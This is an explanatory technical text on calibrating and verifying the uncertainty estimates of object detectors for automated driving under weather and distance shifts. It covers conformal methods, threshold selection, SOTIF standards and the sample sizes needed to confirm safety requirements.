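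In closer comparisons, better performance does not always come with better calibration. The smallest and least accurate of the three YOLO detectors had the lowest expected calibration error in clear weather. According to *Beyond Classification* (2023), the detectors RetinaNet and FCOS had the same average precision for medium-sized objects, but FCOS was better calibrated. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather performance in bad conditions, the largest share of any detector that Mahin and colleagues tested, but its calibration was far worse than YOLO's.

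Accuracy in familiar conditions is a poor guide to the quality of uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs and on handwritten digits, which they shifted or rotated. The least accurate method on normal digits, a form of Bayesian neural network, had by far the best Brier score on strongly altered digits because it was less confident. This method was hard to get working on larger datasets, so it is not a general solution. Doubling the number of filters in the photograph classifiers improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and strong distortions.

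Bilson, McCrory and Pustogvar (2025), in *An uncertainty-aware Bayesian framework for machine learning classification models*, found a similar reversal in land cover classification. Random forests and neural networks did better when the training and test images came from the same year, but the simpler Bayesian model had the lowest Brier score when the years differed. An engineer who chose a model by its score on 2020 data would therefore have picked one with a worse Brier score on 2021 data.

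### What recalibration can repair

Those who want to rely on output uncertainty can reply that poor calibration is correctable, for example with temperature scaling or isotonic regression. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with the share of correct outputs observed at that level, while keeping the outputs in the same order. *Correctness Metric Matters* cites a comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression, a simple correction, beat a detector trained specifically for good calibration by more than 7 points.

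*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that in Kuzucu and colleagues' experiment on foggy street scenes, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0. More than half of the error remained, and the method provides no guarantee for other conditions. Isotonic regression also does not reorder the outputs, so if the detector gives a wrong output higher confidence than a right one, the method cannot reverse that order.

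Recalibration can even make uncertainty estimates worse. When Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the inputs of a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, its median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it. Temperature scaling had fitted the original data too closely to work well on the corrupted data.

One remedy is to recalibrate the model with data from the new conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, notes that this is difficult without labels, and that confidence may be too high for one class or object size and too low for another. A single correction applied to all outputs cannot fix both errors.

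*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how badly a correction without labels can fail. It studies a signal that indicates whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The signal's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark, where decisions at the old threshold were right in only 14% of cases. A threshold chosen with the new data raised this to 87%, but reversing every decision would have given 86%. Temperature scaling could not help, because it does not change the decisions at a fixed threshold. Changing the threshold also works only if the proportion of positive cases has changed, and the system's operator may not know whether it has.

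### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A car could avoid the problem by ignoring confidence scores for unfamiliar images, but high uncertainty may not reliably identify those images. When Ovadia and colleagues tested digit classifiers on images of letters, most methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence. Ensembles did better on photographs and text. In another test, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria received genetic sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 unknown classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

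Other researchers use disagreement between detectors as the warning. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five stop-sign detectors, mostly in simulation. They averaged the five confidence values and used the standard deviation as a proxy for the uncertainty. Fog and low sun affected the detectors most, and greater distance made the results worse.

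Disagreement between the detectors is a good warning while some of them still detect the sign. If three of the five give it a confidence of 0.9 and the other two miss it, the average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Vassilev and colleagues set every confidence below 0.2 to zero, so if fog hides the sign from all five, the standard deviation is zero, just as it would be if all five detected the sign with equal confidence. Their criterion for a safe stop therefore also requires a high average confidence before the car reaches its stopping distance. This requirement reveals the failure in a test, where the researchers know where the sign is, but on the road the detectors give the same output when they all miss a sign as when there is no sign.

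### How wide a margin would have to be

If engineers cannot make the uncertainty estimates accurate, they can still add a margin for the error, but its size is hard to choose. For the plain softmax classifier on CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 under the median distortion. A margin of this size would be too small for about half of the distortions, and a quarter of all the distortions would need more than twice as much. Ensembles reduce the necessary margin, but engineers still would not know which distortion the car will meet.

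Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, guarantees that a system's expected loss on new data stays below a limit α. Engineers use labelled data to adjust a setting of the system, such as a confidence threshold, to meet that limit. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that in one test on photographs with a limit of 10%, the average miss rate was 9.96% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

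The guarantee assumes that the new data come from the same distribution. If they do not, the limit becomes

α + B × D

where B is the greatest possible loss and D the summed total variation distance, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old one. For a miss rate, B is 1. A limit of 10% therefore rises to 40% if D is 0.3. Clear and foggy images are so easy to tell apart that the distance between them is close to its maximum of 1, and the formula would then allow the detector to miss every pedestrian.

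Bad weather is difficult because it lasts for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so a car in fog does not receive a random mixture of images. Researchers have not yet tested such guarantees on a detector's confidence threshold in bad weather. With enough labelled images taken in fog, engineers could set a separate threshold for fog, and D would then depend only on how closely those images resemble the fog on the car's route.

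## How an uncertainty estimate becomes a testable safety requirement

A separate threshold for fog is useful only if someone has decided what it must achieve and how engineers will check this in fog. For road vehicles, ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and ISO/PAS 8800, which extends it to AI, provide the framework.

### From the vehicle to the detector

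Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer sets acceptance criteria for the vehicle as a whole. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, quote a definition of an acceptance criterion as "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example that the automated function must leave no more risk than a competent human driver would. The manufacturer also sets validation targets, which are values used to argue that the vehicle meets its acceptance criteria. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) treats these targets as an amount of testing, in hours or representative miles. Individual parts, such as a detector, have performance targets. Patel and Jung (2026),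 in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, point out that ISO 21448 uses this term without defining it.

Engineers must also look for triggering conditions and judge whether the system's response to them is acceptable. In an example by Putze and colleagues, an automated car is driving behind a lorry with sheets of ice on it. The sensors barely detect the ice, so the car does not increase its distance, and the ice slides off and hits the car. The ice is the triggering condition, which exposes an existing weakness in the sensors.

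Putze and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 because some of its definitions are circular. It traces a hazard back to "hazardous behaviour", which it describes only through hazards and triggering conditions. They see this as an obstacle to measuring risk. This matters in practice because the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in the standard. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) adds that the binding part of the standard has few requirements compared with other standards, and that it permits qualitative as well as quantitative acceptance criteria. The standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment, as Patel and Jung note, so it does not show how far a result from clear weather applies in rain.

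ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has clauses on managing uncertainty and on designing metrics and thresholds. It leaves the hazard analysis to the vehicle level. It sets no detailed product requirements, because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, its developers must identify this and report it to the developers of the surrounding system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's risk criterion has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component. It adds that nobody has yet done this satisfactorily for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. An engineer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 therefore still has to choose the form of the requirement and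 find its numerical values.

### A margin around each box

One form of requirement specifies how often a bounding box, enlarged by a margin, must contain the object. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies this requirement to railway signals. It calculates the margin using conformal prediction, which requires no assumptions about how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

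Engineers run the finished detector on n labelled objects that it did not see in training. They measure how far each predicted edge lies from the labelled one and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If α is the permitted failure rate, the margin is the error at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 objects and α = 10%, k is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If a new object's error is ranked with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being within the margin. This holds only if the new object comes from the same source as the 99.

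If each of a box's four edges may lie outside its margin in 10% of cases, at least one edge may do so in up to 40%, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) tested such margins on three driving datasets, comparing a margin of fixed width with one that grows with the detector's uncertainty about the box. Overlap in the table is the IoU between the labelled box and the enlarged one.

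| Dataset | All edges within fixed margin | Overlap | All edges within adapted margin | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 75% | 72% | 80% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 43% | 72% | 46% |
| CODA | 72% | 45% | 70% | 51% |

All results exceed the guaranteed 60%. They also exceed the 66% expected if errors at the four edges were independent (0.9⁴), which suggests that these errors often occur in the same boxes. However, an overlap of 43% means that an enlarged box around an object has more than twice the object's area. A planner that treats the whole enlarged box as occupied may treat a free road as blocked. To guarantee 90% for the whole box, engineers would have to reduce α to 2.5% per edge and accept even wider margins.

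Ries and colleagues trained the detector on BDD100K, so CODA was unfamiliar to it, but they calibrated the margins for CODA on CODA's own images. The result shows that engineers can find a valid margin for new conditions if they have labeled images from those conditions. It provides no evidence that a margin calibrated in clear weather would remain valid in fog.

A margin can be added only if the detector returns a box. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that two of the three detectors in the railway study could not meet the required rate with any margin, because they returned no box for some images. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) guarantees that the interval covers the true box with probability 1 − α. A requirement based on this guarantee would apply only to detected objects.

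### A limit on accepted wrong detections

Patel and Jung study another form of requirement, which limits the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts. It also covers boxes that contain no object. The system can meet the limit by rejecting detections whose output uncertainty is above a threshold.

Their detector finds cars in the point clouds of a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It is a deep ensemble of four PointPillars networks, the type that Salay and colleagues used for the stopped car. The system forms a detection only if at least three of the four networks return overlapping boxes. Patel and Jung then calculate two indicators of uncertainty:

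spatial indicator = 1 − average IoU over all pairs of boxes

existence indicator = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4

where s₁ to s₄ are the networks' confidence scores, with 0 for a network that returns no box. Suppose three networks find a car with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their boxes have IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with one another. The spatial indicator is 0.2 and the existence indicator is 0.4.

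A detection is wrong if no labelled car matches it with an IoU of at least 0.5. For each frame, meaning one complete point cloud, Patel and Jung calculate the share of accepted detections that are wrong. The *false acceptance proportion* is the average of these shares over all frames. For example, if one frame has 10 accepted detections with one wrong, another has two with one wrong, and a third has no accepted detections, the shares are 0.1, 0.5 and 0, and the proportion is 0.2. A wrong detection therefore counts for more in a frame with few accepted detections, and a frame where the system rejects every detection gets a share of 0, the best possible value.

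### How Learn then Test selects a threshold

A low threshold rejects more wrong detections but also more correct ones, so engineers want the highest threshold that meets the limit. The method in *Learn then Test* (2021) finds one that keeps the true proportion at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that such a guarantee holds however good or bad the model is. It works as follows:

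1. The engineers list candidate thresholds before they look at the selection data.
2. They start with the lowest candidate and assume that its true false acceptance proportion is above α.
3. They calculate a p-value, which is small if data as good as theirs would be unlikely under this assumption. If p is at most δ, the candidate passes and they move on to the next one.
4. They stop at the first candidate that fails and keep the last one that passed.

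Because the order is fixed, many candidate thresholds can be tested without dividing δ among them. An unacceptable threshold can be chosen only if the first unacceptable candidate on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Patel and Jung use the smaller of two bounds as the p-value. For n frames with a measured proportion A below α, these are

exp(−n h), where h = A ln(A/α) + (1 − A) ln[(1 − A)/(1 − α)]

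and e × P(X ≤ nA, rounded up), where X is the number of successes in n trials with probability α. With 1,500 frames and a limit of 1%, a measured proportion of 0.3% gives p = 0.006 and passes at δ = 5%. A proportion of 0.6% gives p ≈ 0.19 and fails, although it is below the limit.

### Testing the threshold in another condition

The guarantee covers only data like those used for the selection. Patel and Jung therefore take a threshold selected in one condition, such as clear weather, and test it unchanged in another, such as rain. From new frames in the rain, they calculate a 95% interval for the false acceptance proportion and compare it with the limit. The intervals in this table are invented for a limit of 1%:

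| Outcome | Example interval | What engineers can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 0.2% to 0.8% | Use the threshold in rain, provided that enough real objects still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | 1.4% to 3.0% | Select another threshold for rain, restrict driving in rain, or add protection elsewhere in the car |
| Not determined | 0.5% to 2.0% | Record more data in rain, and treat rain as unverified |

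If even the lowest candidate threshold fails in clear weather, the engineers have no threshold to transfer. They then need more data, or a different limit from whoever allocates risk at the vehicle level.

A separate threshold for rain requires a signal that indicates rain, and the engineers must allow for errors in this signal. They could instead select one threshold that passes both with and without rain. A common threshold for near and far distances was never shown to exceed the limit, but it kept fewer correct detections at near distances than a threshold selected for that range.

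### The smallest sample that can confirm a limit

Engineers can calculate how much data they need before they record any. Suppose that the true proportion is just above the limit α, and that each independent unit of data is either free of wrong detections or contains nothing else. The chance that n units are all free of them is then about (1 − α)ⁿ. This chance must be no greater than the permitted error probability δ′:

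(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ′

n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α)

Patel and Jung set δ′ to 5% for selecting a threshold and to 2.5% for testing it. The formula gives these minimum numbers:

| Limit | Units to select a threshold | Units to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

A limit ten times as strict requires about ten times as much data. The same formula gives the 15,000 approaches for Pai's sign detector and the 956 images for the uncertainty wrapper.

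These numbers are minimums because they assume perfect results. If one unit contains only wrong detections, Patel and Jung's method needs about 570 units to select a threshold at 1%, instead of 299. A stricter error probability adds fewer units. If a safety argument depends on ten outcomes at once, the error probability for each test should be divided by ten, which raises the minimum for each test at 1% from 368 to 597.

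### What counts as an independent unit

Like Pai's successive images of a sign, successive LiDAR frames are not independent. The labelled frames in nuScenes, one of the study's two datasets, are half a second apart and come from scenes about 20 seconds long, so forty frames of a bush that looks like a car are closer to one observation than to forty. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800 also treats nearly identical frames in the training and test data as a lack of independence.

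They therefore ran the evaluation twice, first with frames as the units and then with whole recorded sequences. Each run covered 240 cases, combining eight transfers between conditions, two indicators, three limits and five random divisions of the data. The test classified 168 cases as either applicable or not applicable when frames were the units, but only five when sequences were. All five were classified as applicable, on nuScenes at a limit of 10%.

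The nuScenes and KITTI datasets are too small to support limits below 10%. The 150 validation scenes in nuScenes leave 68 for selecting a threshold and 67 for testing it, which is enough only for the 10% limit. KITTI has 45 validation drives, too few for any of the limits once they are divided between selection and testing. Only 24 of the 150 nuScenes scenes show rain in daylight. Selecting and testing a threshold for rain at the 1% limit would take at least 667 independent sequences, about 28 times as many.

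Counting sequences is safer, but it discards information because forty frames of a busy street contain more than one frame does. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per sequence and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 frames per scene and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 68 scenes would count as about 309 independent frames. That would be just enough to select a threshold at 1% if there were no wrong detections, but the 67 remaining scenes would be too few to test it. Patel and Jung have not yet measured the correlation. Even the sequences may not be fully independent, since nuScenes contains scenes cut from the same drive on the same day.

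### Results at far distance and in rain

The single-frame results are indications, with no guaranteed error probability. Patel and Jung fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, but could not select a threshold for 0.1% or 0.01% because no condition had 2,995 frames for the selection. At 1%, the clearest failure came after a change of dataset and detector. A threshold on the spatial indicator from nuScenes was not applicable on KITTI in any of the five data splits. Two changes of distance had the same result in some splits, but no change of weather did.

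Patel and Jung also used exploratory limits of 5% and 10% to see where the test would reach a decision. At 10%, thresholds set at near distance exceeded the limit at far distance, and thresholds set in clear weather exceeded it in rain. This happened for at least one indicator in at least four of the five divisions. The thresholds were applicable in the opposite directions, from far to near and from rain to clear weather.

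The table shows what changed along with these failures. AUROC, a common measure of separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
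| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, the existence indicator separated wrong detections from correct ones as well as before, yet the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 to 0.17. A short calculation explains much of the rise. In clear weather, 33% of all detections were wrong, but only 12% of the accepted ones, taken together, were. A wrong detection was therefore about 0.28 times as likely to get through as a correct one. If this ratio stayed the same in rain, where 42% of detections were wrong, the wrong share among accepted detections would be

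0.42 × 0.28 / (0.42 × 0.28 + 0.58) = 0.17

Patel and Jung measured this share. The false acceptance proportion started lower, at 0.09, and rose more because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. An engineer who checked only whether the indicator still worked in rain would have found no problem. Rain may not be the cause, since the 24 rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic.

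The spatial indicator separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but its scale shifted. Its typical value for a correct detection was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes. Because Patel and Jung trained a separate detector for each dataset, the same problem could also arise when a supplier retrains a network and keeps its old threshold.

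The size of these effects is specific to the detectors in the study. Patel and Jung tested one architecture, one way of estimating uncertainty and one object class, cars. They trained the nuScenes networks for about half the usual number of passes over the data. The labels are another weakness. In one KITTI example, the transferred threshold accepted 1,536 detections that were counted as wrong and had little or no overlap with any labelled object. Some of these may be real cars that the annotators missed, but nobody has counted how many.

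### Why missed objects need their own target

Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds selected in the condition where the car would use them kept a median of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main reason for the low retention. With these detectors and indicators, meeting a 1% limit means rejecting most of the real cars the system detects.

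The vote among the four networks had already removed other detections. After the vote, the nuScenes detector found only 40% of the labelled cars, although the labels include very distant and barely visible ones. Keeping 29% of those detected cars would leave the planner with about 12% of all labelled cars.

A limit on false acceptances cannot prevent a system from rejecting too many detections, and rejecting more makes the limit easier to meet. A system that rejects everything has a false acceptance proportion of zero. A system that accepts detections in fewer than 1% of frames meets a 1% limit even when every accepted detection is wrong. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the planner. Engineers would derive it from the same acceptance criterion and test it in the same conditions.

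A limit on misses alone has the opposite weakness, because a detector can meet it while producing many false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a work in progress, reports first results for bad weather and darkness, with the YOLOv8x detector allowed to miss 20% of objects. On photographs taken in bad weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when one threshold was used for all conditions, but only about 19% in every kind of weather when each had its own threshold. On BDD100K, it missed 28% to 36% at night with a threshold set for clear days. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. If such an image contained ten correct detections, between 81% and 92% of its accepted boxes would be wrong.

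Sometimes no threshold can meet both targets. Lowering the threshold removes wrong detections, and raising it recovers rejected objects, but neither recovers an object that the networks never detected. The developers then need a better detector or a narrower operational design domain.

### A sample requirement

With both targets, a requirement for the driverless shuttle could take this form, with the blanks in italics:

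> In *condition*, on average at most *limit* of the accepted detections in a frame are wrong. The threshold keeps at least *retention* of the correct detections, and the planner receives detections of at least *detection share* of the labelled pedestrians. A test confirms each of these values with an error probability of at most *error probability*. The test includes at least *number* *independent units*, none of which were used to train the detector or select the threshold.

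The values in this example are invented:

| Blank | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Rain by day, pedestrians up to 40 metres away | Analysis of triggering conditions |
| Limit | 1% | Acceptance criterion for the vehicle |
| Detection share | 95% | Acceptance criterion for the vehicle |
| Retention | 98% | Detection share divided by the share that the detector finds before rejection, here 97% |
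| Error probability | 2.5% for each value | Safety analysis |
| Independent unit | One recorded drive, each on a different rainy day | Analysis of how similar the recordings are |
| Number | 368 | Minimum for the strictest value, here the 1% limit |

If the 2.5% applied to all three values together, each would get a third of it, and the minimum would rise to 477 drives. A single wrong detection in any drive would raise the minimum further.

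The 1% and the 95% are the hardest values to set. Patel and Jung do not derive a limit from an acceptance criterion, because they consider that step part of the argument for the whole vehicle. Engineers could obtain both numbers by working backwards from the hazard, as Pai did for the sign detector, but they would have to include the tracker and the planner in the calculation.

There may be too few rainy days to record enough drives for the test. If the shuttle's operator records only 100 suitable drives and none contains a wrong detection, the lowest limit the test can confirm is 3.6%. The shuttle would then have to stay in the depot when it rains until there are enough recordings, unless the people responsible for the vehicle's overall risk can justify the higher limit.
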